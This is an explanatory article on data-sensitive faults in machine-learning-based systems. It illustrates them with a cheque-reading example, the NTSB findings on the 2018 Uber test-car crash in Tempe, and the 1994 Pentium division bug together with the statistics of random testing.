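# Data-sensitive faults in machine learning systems

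## What a data-sensitive fault is and where it lies in a learning system

A data-sensitive fault is a defect in a computer system that causes a failure only when the system receives a particular pattern of data. The defect can go unnoticed in a product for years because the system works correctly on other inputs. The term comes from software engineering and predates the wide use of machine learning. It suits systems with a learned component because a model trained on examples will be right on most inputs and wrong on some, and nobody can list the wrong ones in advance.

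*Testing Machine Learning based Systems*, a survey of 70 studies by Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues, applies the term "data-sensitive fault" to machine learning systems. It defines a system as "machine learning based" if at least one of its components relies on machine learning. The rest is ordinary software, which prepares the input, handles special cases and acts on the model's output. It is harder than it seems to tell whether a fault lies in the model or in the software around it.

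### The definition and its contrast

The ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 vocabulary (2017) defines a data-sensitive fault, also called a pattern-sensitive fault, as a "fault that causes a failure in response to some particular pattern of data". It defines a program-sensitive fault as a "fault that causes a failure when some particular sequence of program steps is executed". Both terms were already cross-referenced as narrower terms under "fault" in IEEE's *Software Engineering Terminology* (1990), a glossary that has since been superseded.

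A routine that computes an average by dividing a total by the number of entries works for every list except the empty one, where it divides by zero. This fault is data-sensitive because a particular pattern of data, the empty list, triggers it. In another program, one routine closes a file and another writes to it. The program may run for months before a user's commands trigger the two routines in that order and it crashes, whatever the file contains. This fault is program-sensitive because the order of the routines triggers it.

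Both definitions rest on the difference between a fault and a failure. IEEE defines a failure as the inability of a system or one of its parts to perform its required functions at the required level of performance. A fault in a program is an incorrect step, process or data definition. According to a note in the glossary, specialists in fault tolerance hold that a person's mistake leaves a fault in the hardware or software, and the fault results in a failure. In the averaging routine, the mistake is forgetting the empty list, the fault is the missing check, and the failure is the crash. The 2017 vocabulary adds a broader sense of "fault", a defect in a system that could lead to an error if activated. This sense matters for learned components because their defects may not be in any line of code.

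The word "data-sensitive" describes what activates a defect, not what the defect is. Feinbube, Tröger and Polze (2016), in *The landscape of software failure cause models*, argue for separating the two. They call the circumstances in which a dormant fault takes effect "fault activation conditions". Of the 156 papers they classified, many dealt only with source code defects, and models of activation were rare.

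### A misread cheque

Suppose a bank processes cheques by machine. A learned model classifies each handwritten digit in the amount box as a number from 0 to 9. Ordinary software then combines the digits, finds the account and makes the payment. A customer writes a cheque for £710, but the top stroke of the 7 is very short and the model outputs a 1, so the amount becomes £110.

That wrong output is a misprediction. It leads to a failure only if the rest of the system doesn't catch it. The customer has also written the amount in words. If the software compares the words with the digits, it finds a mismatch and passes the cheque to a clerk, who pays £710. The system has then done what the bank requires, even though the model was wrong. If the software makes no comparison, the bank pays £110, which is a failure.

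In the second case the fault is the missing comparison, or the lack of some other safeguard that would have done the same job. This fault was present from the day the bank installed the system, even while the bank paid other cheques correctly, whereas the misprediction is specific to this cheque. A failure can also occur without a misprediction. For example, the model may read every digit correctly while a bug in the account lookup sends the money to the wrong person. Engineers can look for the cause of such a failure by the usual methods.

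### The argument for placing the fault in the system

Riccio and colleagues derive their use of the term by starting from the limits of learning. They argue that a model cannot score perfectly on test data for any non-trivial problem, because perfect generalisation from training data is generally impossible and because the data can be noisy. They call the resulting probability of a misprediction "uncertainty". Taken literally, the premise is too strong, since a model can get every image in a small and easy test set right. The argument still works with a weaker claim that is hard to dispute, namely that no score on a finite test set rules out mispredictions on future inputs.

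In classical software, testers look for faults so that programmers can remove them, but nobody can remove all of a model's mispredictions. Riccio and colleagues therefore place the requirement on the system rather than the model. A robust system should detect the uncertainty and take countermeasures, so that no failure follows even when the model is wrong. They propose to regard a system's inability to do this as a data-sensitive fault. The main goal of testing, then, is to find the subset of mispredictions that lead to system failures.

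Requiring a system to cope with mispredictions is a choice that does not follow from the fact that they will happen. It is a reasonable choice, and engineers make the same one about components that wear out. But no known safeguard stops every misprediction. The cheque system with its comparison still pays the wrong amount when the model misreads the digits and the software misreads the words as the same amount. Read strictly, the requirement means that nearly every learning system has a data-sensitive fault, so the label alone does not separate a careful design from a careless one. The difference lies in how many mispredicted inputs get past the safeguards and how often those inputs occur.

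### The failure region and its weight

A little notation makes this precise. The input space *X* is the set of all inputs the system could receive; for the bank, all possible images of a cheque. Let *M* be the set of inputs on which the model is wrong. Let *G* be the set of inputs on which something in the rest of the system would keep a wrong output from becoming a failure, by a check, a refusal or a person. The failure region *F* is the part of *M* that lies outside *G*:

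*F* = *M* \ *G*

Inputs do not all occur equally often. The operational profile *P* gives the probability of each input in actual use, and the probability of failure on the next input is the total weight of the failure region under that profile:

*P*(*F*) = sum of *P*(*x*) over all *x* in *F* = *P*(*M*) × (1 − *c*)

Here *c* is the share of mispredictions, weighted by how often they occur, that the guard stops. The failure region gets smaller if a better model reduces *P*(*M*) or a better guard raises *c*.

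In an invented example, the bank handles 100,000 cheques a day and the model misreads the amount on 0.5% of them, which is 500. A guard that compares the model's reading with the written words stops 90% of these errors, so 50 wrong payments a day remain. The engineers could cut this to 25 either by training a model that makes half as many mistakes, if the guard still stops 90% of them, or by keeping the old model and improving the guard until it stops 95%.

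The two repairs are not independent, though. Suppose the new model makes only 250 mistakes a day, but the 250 it no longer makes were all on smudged digits that the comparison was already catching. Accuracy, which measures *M*, has risen from 99.5% to 99.75%. But the 50 mistakes that got past the guard are still there, so the bank makes exactly as many wrong payments as before, and *F*, which is what customers experience, has not changed.

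A guard also sends some cheques to clerks unnecessarily, because the comparison will sometimes misread the words on a cheque whose digits the model read correctly. If that happens on 2% of those cheques, clerks receive 1,990 of them a day. A system that sends every cheque to a clerk has an empty failure region by the definition above, but it is useless. It would still fail in the IEEE sense, because the bank presumably requires the machine to clear a certain number of cheques by itself.

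The probability of failure can change even when the system does not. In much of continental Europe, people write the digit 1 with a long upstroke, which makes it look like a 7 to someone used to a plain vertical line. If the bank opens branches there, *F* stays the same set of images, but some of them now arrive every few minutes. The set itself changes when the engineers retrain the model. As Riccio and colleagues point out, repeated training on the same data may produce different behaviour, so a failure region belongs to one trained model, and a list of known failures may be out of date after the next update.

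### Why the size of the input space matters

Riccio and colleagues also claim that exposing all data-sensitive faults is difficult because the input space of a learning system is "intangibly big". For example, an image of a single digit, at 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey, can take 256 to the power 784 forms, a number with nearly 1,900 digits. No test programme covers a noticeable fraction of these, and a failure region with low probability can go undetected through a very large number of random tests.

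A large input space does not by itself make a system hard to verify. A routine that adds two 64-bit whole numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, also far too many to try, but an engineer can establish that it is correct because the logic is open to inspection and one argument about carrying digits covers all pairs. There is no such argument for a trained network, because its output for an image depends on a large number of learned weights that people find very hard to interpret, and no written rule defines what makes an image a 7. Riccio and colleagues also call the large input space "the main root cause for faults", which is a stronger claim than they need. The size of the space makes faults hard to find, but their causes are more plausibly in the training data, the model and the design around it.

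Most of those images are grey noise that no one would write on a cheque, so a tester would like to ignore them. The validity domain is the part of the input space that counts as meaningful input for the task. According to the same survey, its borders are often ambiguous and blurred. For example, two honest clerks would disagree about some strokes that fall between a clear 1 and a clear 7. These strokes have no agreed right answer, so there is no fact about whether the model mispredicted them, and the boundary of *M* is blurred too.

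The word "pattern" in the definition implies that failing inputs have something in common. *TOPOMAP* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2026) tested a similar idea. Its method reduces each input to a short numerical description and groups similar inputs into clusters, without looking at the model. The researchers then used a tool called DeepCrime to plant artificial defects in networks by changing how they are built and trained, and recorded which clusters exposed the defects. The revealing inputs tended to sit in a few clusters, often in just one. Choosing inputs by cluster exposed the planted defects with a probability of 100% using 9% of the inputs, against 65% for a random choice of the same number. This is evidence that mispredictions have a structure a tester can exploit. However, the study covered planted defects in models on their own, so its results concern the shape of *M* and don't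 show whether the failures that get past a guard cluster in the same way.

### Does the contrast still distinguish anything?

The standard vocabulary defines data-sensitive faults alongside program-sensitive ones, and Raju (2021) applies both definitions to machine learning in *Mutation Testing framework for Machine Learning*. For a learned model, though, the distinction seems to disappear. Riccio and colleagues observe that the code of a machine learning component is usually a plain sequence of calls to library functions, and that a single test input is enough to run all of it. A simple network that classifies digits, for example, multiplies and adds in the same order for a 3 as for an 8, so the sequence of steps can't distinguish the inputs on which it fails. Every input-dependent failure of such a model is therefore data-sensitive, and calling one data-sensitive gives an engineer no further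 information about it.

One reply is that the contrast was never sharp. In an ordinary program the input largely decides which steps run, so a failure that follows a certain sequence of steps usually follows a certain pattern of data as well. The two definitions don't exclude each other. This reply shows that the terms are consistent, but not that "data-sensitive fault" is a useful one.

The term "data-sensitive fault" excludes faults that show on every input. If the software hands the digit reader pixel values from 0 to 255 when the model was trained on values from 0 to 1, the results will probably be bad throughout, and someone will notice in the first test. A data-sensitive fault can pass that test because it shows only on some inputs. A tester who knows that a fault is data-sensitive also knows to vary the inputs, since measuring how much of the code the tests have run is pointless when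 one image runs all of it.

The distinction between data-sensitive and program-sensitive faults applies fully to the whole system, because the software around the model has branches, queues and restarts. Suppose the cheque system correctly rejects a doubtful reading and places the cheque in the clerk's queue, but the server restarts before the clerk opens the queue and its contents are lost. The cheque goes unpaid. This fault in the safeguard is program-sensitive, and no collection of difficult handwriting will reveal it. The term "data-sensitive" is therefore useful for describing a system's faults, though it adds very little to a description of a model alone. That is some reason to apply it to systems, as Riccio and colleagues do.

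### Other uses of the term

Rahal, Ahmed and Samuelsson (2023), in *Machine Learning Data Suitability and Performance Testing Using Fault Injection Testing Framework*, use "data sensitive faults" to mean faults that a tester deliberately puts into the data. They tested models from analytical chemistry that predict how long a compound takes to pass through a separation column, using two sets of measurements with 876 and 870 records. In one procedure they removed the training data in steps of 10%, and in another they removed records of one class of compound in the same way. After each step they retrained the models and measured the errors. In most of their experiments the models were more robust with larger training sets, and gradient boosting (a method that combines many small decision trees) did better than support vector regression when little data was left.

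This is a sensible experiment, but its usage reverses the IEEE definition. In the IEEE sense, data trigger a fault that is already in the system. In the experiment, the fault is in the training data and changes the model that training produces. A shortage of records may well lead the model to mispredict some kinds of compound later. The shortage is then a cause of the weakness, while a pattern in the inputs the model receives in use activates it. The phrase "resilient to data-sensitive faults" can have either meaning in this literature, so readers need to check which one the writer intends.

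*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) uses the word "fault" more narrowly. As De Vita and colleagues restate its definition, a fault is an inadequacy of the learned component for its task, caused by a human mistake in development or training. The paper starts from the premise that a network can go wrong even when the code that builds it has no bugs, for instance because someone set a learning parameter badly or trained it on an unrepresentative dataset. Humbatova and colleagues examined 1,059 items from GitHub and Stack Overflow and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. The interviews confirmed that many such problems never reach a code repository, as 27 of the taxonomy's 92 most specific categories came only from the interviews.

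Under this definition, the misread £710 cheque may not involve a fault. If the engineers collected too few sevens with short top strokes, they made a mistake and the model is faulty. If they trained it as well as anyone could and it still outputs a 1, the model is imperfect but not faulty. Riccio and colleagues would find a fault in either case, provided the bank pays the wrong amount. The disagreement is odd because the two papers share five authors. It is also smaller than it looks, because leaving out the comparison with the written words is a human mistake too, made when designing the system rather than when training the model. The narrower definition leaves out the design of everything around the learned component.

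Other writers define faults and failures differently. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) treats a fault as the root cause of a failure and includes poor data at the time of use, so a smudge on the cheque could count as the fault. Feinbube and colleagues define a software fault as a minimal set of deviations from correct code, which excludes a network with correct code but incorrect weights. Myllyaho and colleagues regard learned models as faulty by nature. De Vita and colleagues use "failure" for any incorrect prediction, so a failure in their experiments corresponds only to a misprediction in the cheque example and may do no harm.

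Riccio and colleagues are not fully consistent either. They write that tests of a model in isolation are meant to find faults due to a poor architecture or training process, which puts the fault back inside the model. The choice of words matters in practice because it influences who is asked to make the repair. A bank that treats the £110 payment as a fault in the training data will send someone to collect more examples of sevens. If it blames the model, it will pay for more training. Someone will ask why the software never compared the digits with the words only if the bank looks for the fault in the system. That comparison would also have stopped many misreadings of digits other than 7.

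## The 2018 Uber test-car crash: wrong classifications that the system did not guard against

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and software. The software was driving, and an Uber employee, the vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. As with the misread cheque, the trouble began when a classifier produced wrong outputs, and the software that acted on them did nothing to limit the harm.

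The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. NTSB investigators used the car's recorded data to reconstruct what the software computed in the seconds before impact.

### The last six seconds

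The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software combined these data and classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path and planned the car's movements to avoid it.

Herzberg was walking from the central reservation, on the car's left, towards the right-hand side of the road. She had to cross two turning lanes and then two through lanes. The car was in the right-hand through lane, doing about 44 mph.

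| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
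| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No change | No change | Operator takes the wheel, which disengages the software |

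The car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. Some accounts give slightly different figures because they rely on the NTSB's preliminary findings. Fortune (2018), for example, reported that the system determined that emergency braking was needed 1.3 seconds before impact, and *Savvy* (2024), a paper on autonomous vehicle design, repeats the number.

### Why the predicted path was wrong

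The software predicted an object's path from the object's goal and tracking history. The goal depended on how the software classified the object. For example, the software normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. The tracking history was the series of places where the sensors had already located the object.

Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier tracking history. At 4.2 seconds before impact, it treated Herzberg as a newly found vehicle and predicted that she would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds, she had kept the same class long enough to build up some history, and the software predicted that she would drive along the next lane, parallel to the car. Then the class changed again. Neither prediction put her in the car's lane, so neither triggered braking. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), an analysis of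 responsibility for the crash, also links the lack of a collision warning to this loss of information.

Her positions alone would have given a better prediction. When the radar first detected her, she was about 3 metres from the kerb of the central reservation. By 3.9 seconds before the crash, she had moved roughly 3 metres further, based on the road's measurements, and had just entered the left through lane. At the same pace, she would cover another 7 metres before the crash, which would put her in front of the car. This estimate is rough, but it doesn't depend on what kind of object she was.

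The design also did not account for people crossing away from a marked crossing, and it assigned no goal to pedestrians elsewhere on the road. The software could still predict such a person's path from their observed speed, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

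### The one-second delay

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², about 0.7 g, or for braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When it detected one, it held back its planned braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

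The NTSB found that the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. The alarm came a second later, 0.2 seconds before impact. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, however, the software alerted the operator during the delay.

If the car could still avoid the collision within its braking limits after the delay, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded the alarm and slowed down gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. The NTSB accepted that a short delay may be reasonable in a system still under development, but concluded that withholding emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk.

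By a rough calculation, removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. If it had started braking at once, within its limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph, because the braking force needed more than a second to build up. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been just over 20 mph. The better chance to avoid the crash came earlier, while the software was predicting the wrong path.

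### Which parts were the model's errors

The wrong classes were mispredictions. "Bicycle" was partly right, since the pedestrian was pushing one, but it led the software to predict wrongly that she would travel along her lane. The other problems came from engineers' choices about how to use the classes. They chose to discard an object's tracking history when its class changed, to treat unknown objects as stationary, to assign no goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, and to delay emergency braking.

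The NTSB is not entirely clear about where the first kind of error ends. It writes in one passage that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was away from a crossing, and in another that the system could identify pedestrians but would not predict that they would cross away from a crossing. The second account fits the software better, since a rule for pedestrians away from crossings would be pointless if the software could never recognise one. The design therefore explains the wrong predicted path, but the wrong class was more probably the classifier's own error.

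Under the IEEE definition, the pattern of data that triggered the failure was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crossing, captured over several seconds of sensor data rather than in a single image. The fault was that the software carried on as before when the classification was unstable, although it could have slowed the car.

This fault had been hard to notice, even though Uber's test cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times, because relatively few people walked or cycled there. In June 2018 the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on that stretch in a day, compared with about 16,800 vehicles a day on the northbound side. A nearby concert had probably raised the pedestrian and cyclist counts. Still, operators told the NTSB that they had encountered people crossing the road outside pedestrian crossings. Uber had foreseen this hazard and used motorised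 dummies to train operators for it, but it relied on the operators to deal with it.

### What a cautious response would cost

*Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a paper on conflicting goals in autonomous vehicles, argues that the car had no robust strategy for handling inaccurate sensor data and reaching a decision. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI safety, cites the crash as a reason for systems to detect unfamiliar inputs and fall back on conservative behaviour.

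The simplest such fallback is to slow down for any object in the car's path, whatever its class. This rule doesn't need a learned supervisor to predict when the classifier will be wrong. In Tempe, though, it would have applied only from 1.5 seconds before impact, when the software first placed the object partly in the car's lane. By then, the car could no longer stop in time within its braking limits.

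The system could have used a rule that acted earlier, slowing the car whenever an object in a neighbouring lane kept changing class. The car was about 72 metres from the point of impact 3.8 seconds before the crash. Braking at half the permitted maximum would have stopped it in about 64 metres. Even gentler braking might have prevented the collision, because a slower car would have given Herzberg more time to get across.

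The rule would also make the car slow down for many harmless objects. Suppose it caused one unnecessary slowdown in every hundred trips. Over 50,000 trips, that would be 500 slowdowns, and in each one the driver behind might hit the car. NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. NTSB does not attribute these to unnecessary braking, but they show that rear-end collisions were a real risk. That risk is a good reason not to make an emergency stop every time an object's class changes, but a much weaker reason not to slow down gently while the software gathers more data.

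The car had a second safeguard, Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had it switched off whenever its own software was driving. In 2018 Fortune reported Uber's explanation that this reduced the potential for "erratic behavior". According to the final report, Uber did this because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

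Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was meant to protect pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the conditions on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

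### The operator as the guard

The NTSB named the operator's inattention, rather than the software, as the probable cause of the crash. It found that she had failed to watch the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Records showed that the phone was streaming a television programme. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

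On this reading, the operator was the system's guard against wrong classifications, and she failed to do her job. This is a fair description of how Uber meant the system to work. It also explains why the engineers thought they could safely suppress automatic braking.

But this guard was predictably weak. The NTSB points out that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and worse when it rarely fails. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Improving the model can therefore make the operator less attentive, which can cancel out the improvement. If the model makes half as many mistakes but the operator misses 20% of them instead of 10%, the probability of failure stays the same.

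Uber also had evidence that operators were not always watching the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it reviewed some video from inside its cars and caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. But supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and about five months before the crash Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB listed inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors and attributed them to Uber's safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

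IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) reported that NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the actions of both the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem". Some later accounts go further than the NTSB's official finding. For example, *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) says the NTSB named Uber's safety culture as the most likely cause, but the NTSB ranked the operator first among the causes.

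The two explanations are compatible. An attentive operator would probably have prevented this crash, but the software would still have mishandled the next person who crossed in the same way. A software fault like this matters more in later driverless fleets, which have no operator to step in.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. It went back to two people per car and installed cameras that sound an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. The updated software kept an object's tracking history when its class changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard even when this could only soften an impact, and raised the limit on how fast braking could build up, from 5 to 20 m/s³. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber had resolved the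 original conflict between the two systems by moving its own radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority.

When the NTSB asked what difference the changes would have made, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, when she was about 88 metres away. It predicted that she would cross the car's path and began braking with more than 4 seconds left. Uber said this would have prevented the crash.

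This result is encouraging, but Uber produced it itself, for a crash it already knew about. It also doesn't show that the new safeguards work when a classification is wrong, because the new software classified the pedestrian correctly. A more useful test would have fed the original sequence of wrong classes into the new path prediction.

Uber also told the NTSB that removing the delay had not increased the number of false alarms. It was then testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph. A car needs more than three times as much distance to brake from 45 mph as from 25 mph, so at the higher speed it has to react to objects that are further away and harder to classify. The Pittsburgh tests are therefore weak evidence of how often the car would have braked unnecessarily at the speeds it drove in Tempe.

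## The Pentium division error: why random testing misses rare input patterns

Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash without exposing the fault in their software. How much such a record proves is easier to work out when the fault is in conventional hardware, such as Intel's Pentium processor. In 1994, the year after the chip's release, a mathematician found that it sometimes divided wrongly. The chip has no learned component, and outside engineers later established which inputs trigger the fault and how often they occur.

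The best-known example of the error is 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727. The correct answer begins 1.33382, but a faulty Pentium returned 1.33374. *details of FDIV bug in Pentium* (Coe, 1994) shows that multiplying the faulty result by 3,145,727 gives 4,195,579, which is 256 too low. The chip did nearly all other divisions correctly and gave no warning when it got one wrong.

### Five wrong entries in a lookup table

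Intel's previous processor, the 486, did long division in binary and produced one binary digit of the answer per step. The Pentium divides in base 4, so each step produces two. At each step the circuit chooses a digit of the quotient, subtracts that multiple of the divisor from the remainder, and multiplies what is left by 4. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, writes this as

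*p*ₖ₊₁ = 4(*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ*d*)

where *d* is the divisor, *p*ₖ is the remainder at step *k* and *q*ₖ is the digit for that step.

The hard part of long division is choosing each digit of the quotient. The Pentium makes this easier by allowing the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. If one digit is slightly too large, a negative digit at the next step corrects it, just as 29 is 3 tens minus 1. Because the choice can be approximate, the chip looks up each digit in a table of 2,048 entries using only the first few bits of the remainder and the divisor.

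The chosen digit can't be too far off, though. The method works as long as the remainder is at most 8/3 of the divisor in magnitude. Some digit *q*ₖ then brings *p*ₖ − *q*ₖ*d* within 2/3 of the divisor in magnitude, and multiplying by 4 gives a next remainder of at most 8/3 of the divisor again. Five entries at the upper edge of the table should have held a 2 but held a 0. When the circuit used one of them, it subtracted nothing, the next remainder was about 10 times the divisor, and later digits could not correct the answer.

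Intel said that a script had left out the five entries while copying the table into the chip. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which is based on reading the table from the circuits under a microscope, gives a different explanation. Sixteen entries were missing, 11 of which never affect a result. The 16 are the ones that would be missing if someone had drawn the table's upper boundary along the wrong line, so that explanation fits the evidence better than a copying error.

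Five of the 2,048 entries are bad, but few divisions reach them. Edelman shows that the circuit can reach a bad entry only from the entry directly below it, and only if the divisor begins with one of five bit patterns followed by six 1s. About 0.5% of random divisors begin this way, and even with those divisors, very few numerators lead to the bad entry. The divisor 3,145,727, which equals 3 × 2²⁰ − 1, qualifies because in binary it is a 1 and a 0 followed by twenty 1s.

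In single precision, which stores about seven decimal digits, Pratt (1995) counted 1,738 failing pairs of operands out of about 70 trillion, or one in 40 billion (*Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*). The count ignores signs and powers of two, which don't affect whether a division fails. In double precision, which stores about 16 digits, the rate is one in 9 billion.

### Nicely's discovery

Thomas Nicely was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2. According to his account, *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011), he ran the calculation on several computers, worked out each reciprocal in two ways and compared some totals with published values. On 13 June 1994, one of these totals was wrong. He spent months looking for the mistake in his program and found a compiler bug, which he took for the cause.

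On 4 October he noticed that a Pentium and an older 486 gave different sums. He traced the difference to one pair of primes and found that the Pentium got 1/824,633,702,441 wrong. Before blaming the chip, he repeated the division in other programming languages, in a spreadsheet and on a computer on display in an office supply shop. This took him weeks, even though he had a second computer that gave the right answer. His second method of calculation helped less because its code relied partly on the same divider and was slightly wrong too.

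Intel's engineers had already found the fault in their own tests in May or June 1994, and the company had begun to correct new chips without telling customers. *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018), written by the makers of the mathematical program Mathematica, reports that the "huge battery of tests" they run on every version had never triggered the fault naturally.

### Why Intel and IBM disagreed

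Intel published its own estimate in a white paper, *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (Sharangpani and Barton, 1994). Intel assumed that every pattern of bits was equally likely and that a spreadsheet user does 1,000 divisions a day. At one failure in 9 billion divisions, this user would see an error about once every 9 million days. Intel reported this as 27,000 years, although 9 million days is closer to 25,000.

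IBM Research (1994) replied that the numbers in spreadsheets are not random patterns of bits. A computer can't store 4.1 or 1.1 exactly in binary, so 4.1 − 1.1 comes out just below 3 and contains the long run of 1s that makes a divisor dangerous. The researchers did simple sums with random decimal numbers and found that between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 250 of the results were dangerous divisors. They used a rate of 1 in 1,000 and estimated that 1 in 100,000 numerators would then give an error, which makes one error in 100 million divisions. They also assumed that users spend 15 minutes a day recalculating, which comes to 4.2 million divisions, so a user would meet an error about every 24 days.

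The two waiting times differ by a factor of about 375,000. IBM's assumptions about the operands account for a factor of only 90, and the number of divisions per day accounts for the remaining factor of 4,200.

IBM's estimate of how many divisions a user performs each day is the weaker part of its case. In the December 1994 article *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, Gwennap objects that recalculating a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions. The fault is deterministic, so a division that was right the first time will be right every time. Combining IBM's failure rate with Intel's figure of 1,000 divisions a day gives a wait of about 270 years for an error. Gwennap considers even IBM's failure rate an extreme upper bound, because it ignores how often people divide by whole numbers, which cannot trigger the fault. Both companies had a commercial interest in the answer, since IBM made a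 competing processor.

Nicely mostly sided with Intel, pointing out that roughly a million people had used Pentiums for over a year and none had noticed an error. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few users check a quotient. In IBM's own example, a contractor earns $81,919.9968 over 22.5 months. The correct yearly amount is $43,690.67, but the Pentium gave $43,690.53, a 14-cent error that hardly anyone would notice.

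In the notation used for the cheque system, the estimates all used the same failure region *F* and differed only in the operational profile *P*. The following table shows how much the profile affects the estimate.

| Numbers divided | Failure rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Random single-precision numbers | 1 in 40 billion | Pratt |
| Random double-precision numbers | 1 in 9 billion | Pratt |
| Results of simple decimal sums | 1 in 100 million | IBM Research |
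| Results of random arithmetic that starts from the number 1 | 1 in 4 million | Pratt |
| Any number divided by one just below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27 | 1 in 200,000 | Coe, according to Gwennap |
| Whole numbers up to 100, each reduced by a millionth | 1 in 400 | Pratt |

The last row includes only divisions with a relative error of at least one in a million, such as 4.999999/14.999999, for which a faulty Pentium returned 0.333329 instead of 0.33333329. The rate for errors of any size is higher.

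IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December 1994. About a week later Intel offered to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

### How many tests without a failure are enough

Suppose a system fails on a random input with probability *p*. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p* needs a run so long that a system with that rate would get through it at most 5% of the time:

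(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*, the tester needs about 3/*p* tests without a failure.

This comes to 3 million tests for a failure rate of one in a million, and 27 billion for the Pentium's rate of one in 9 billion. A million random divisions would have had a 99.99% chance of missing the fault, and even a billion would have had an 89% chance.

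Still, random testing does find this fault if someone runs enough of it and checks every answer. Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application* gives two million divisions a second as the most a 90 MHz Pentium could manage, so 27 billion divisions would take less than four hours at that rate. After the fault became public, a programmer called Andreas Kaiser left a program computing reciprocals of random numbers for a day, as *Undocumented Corner* describes. Coe quotes him as trying about 25 billion numbers, and he found 23 that failed.

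Intel's pre-release tests evidently fell short of this. Before a chip exists, engineers can only simulate it, which is far slower than running it, so they rely heavily on hand-picked tests. Pratt points out that if the engineers believe the circuit can never reach certain table entries, they write no tests for them, and the belief goes unchecked. Random tests don't depend on such beliefs.

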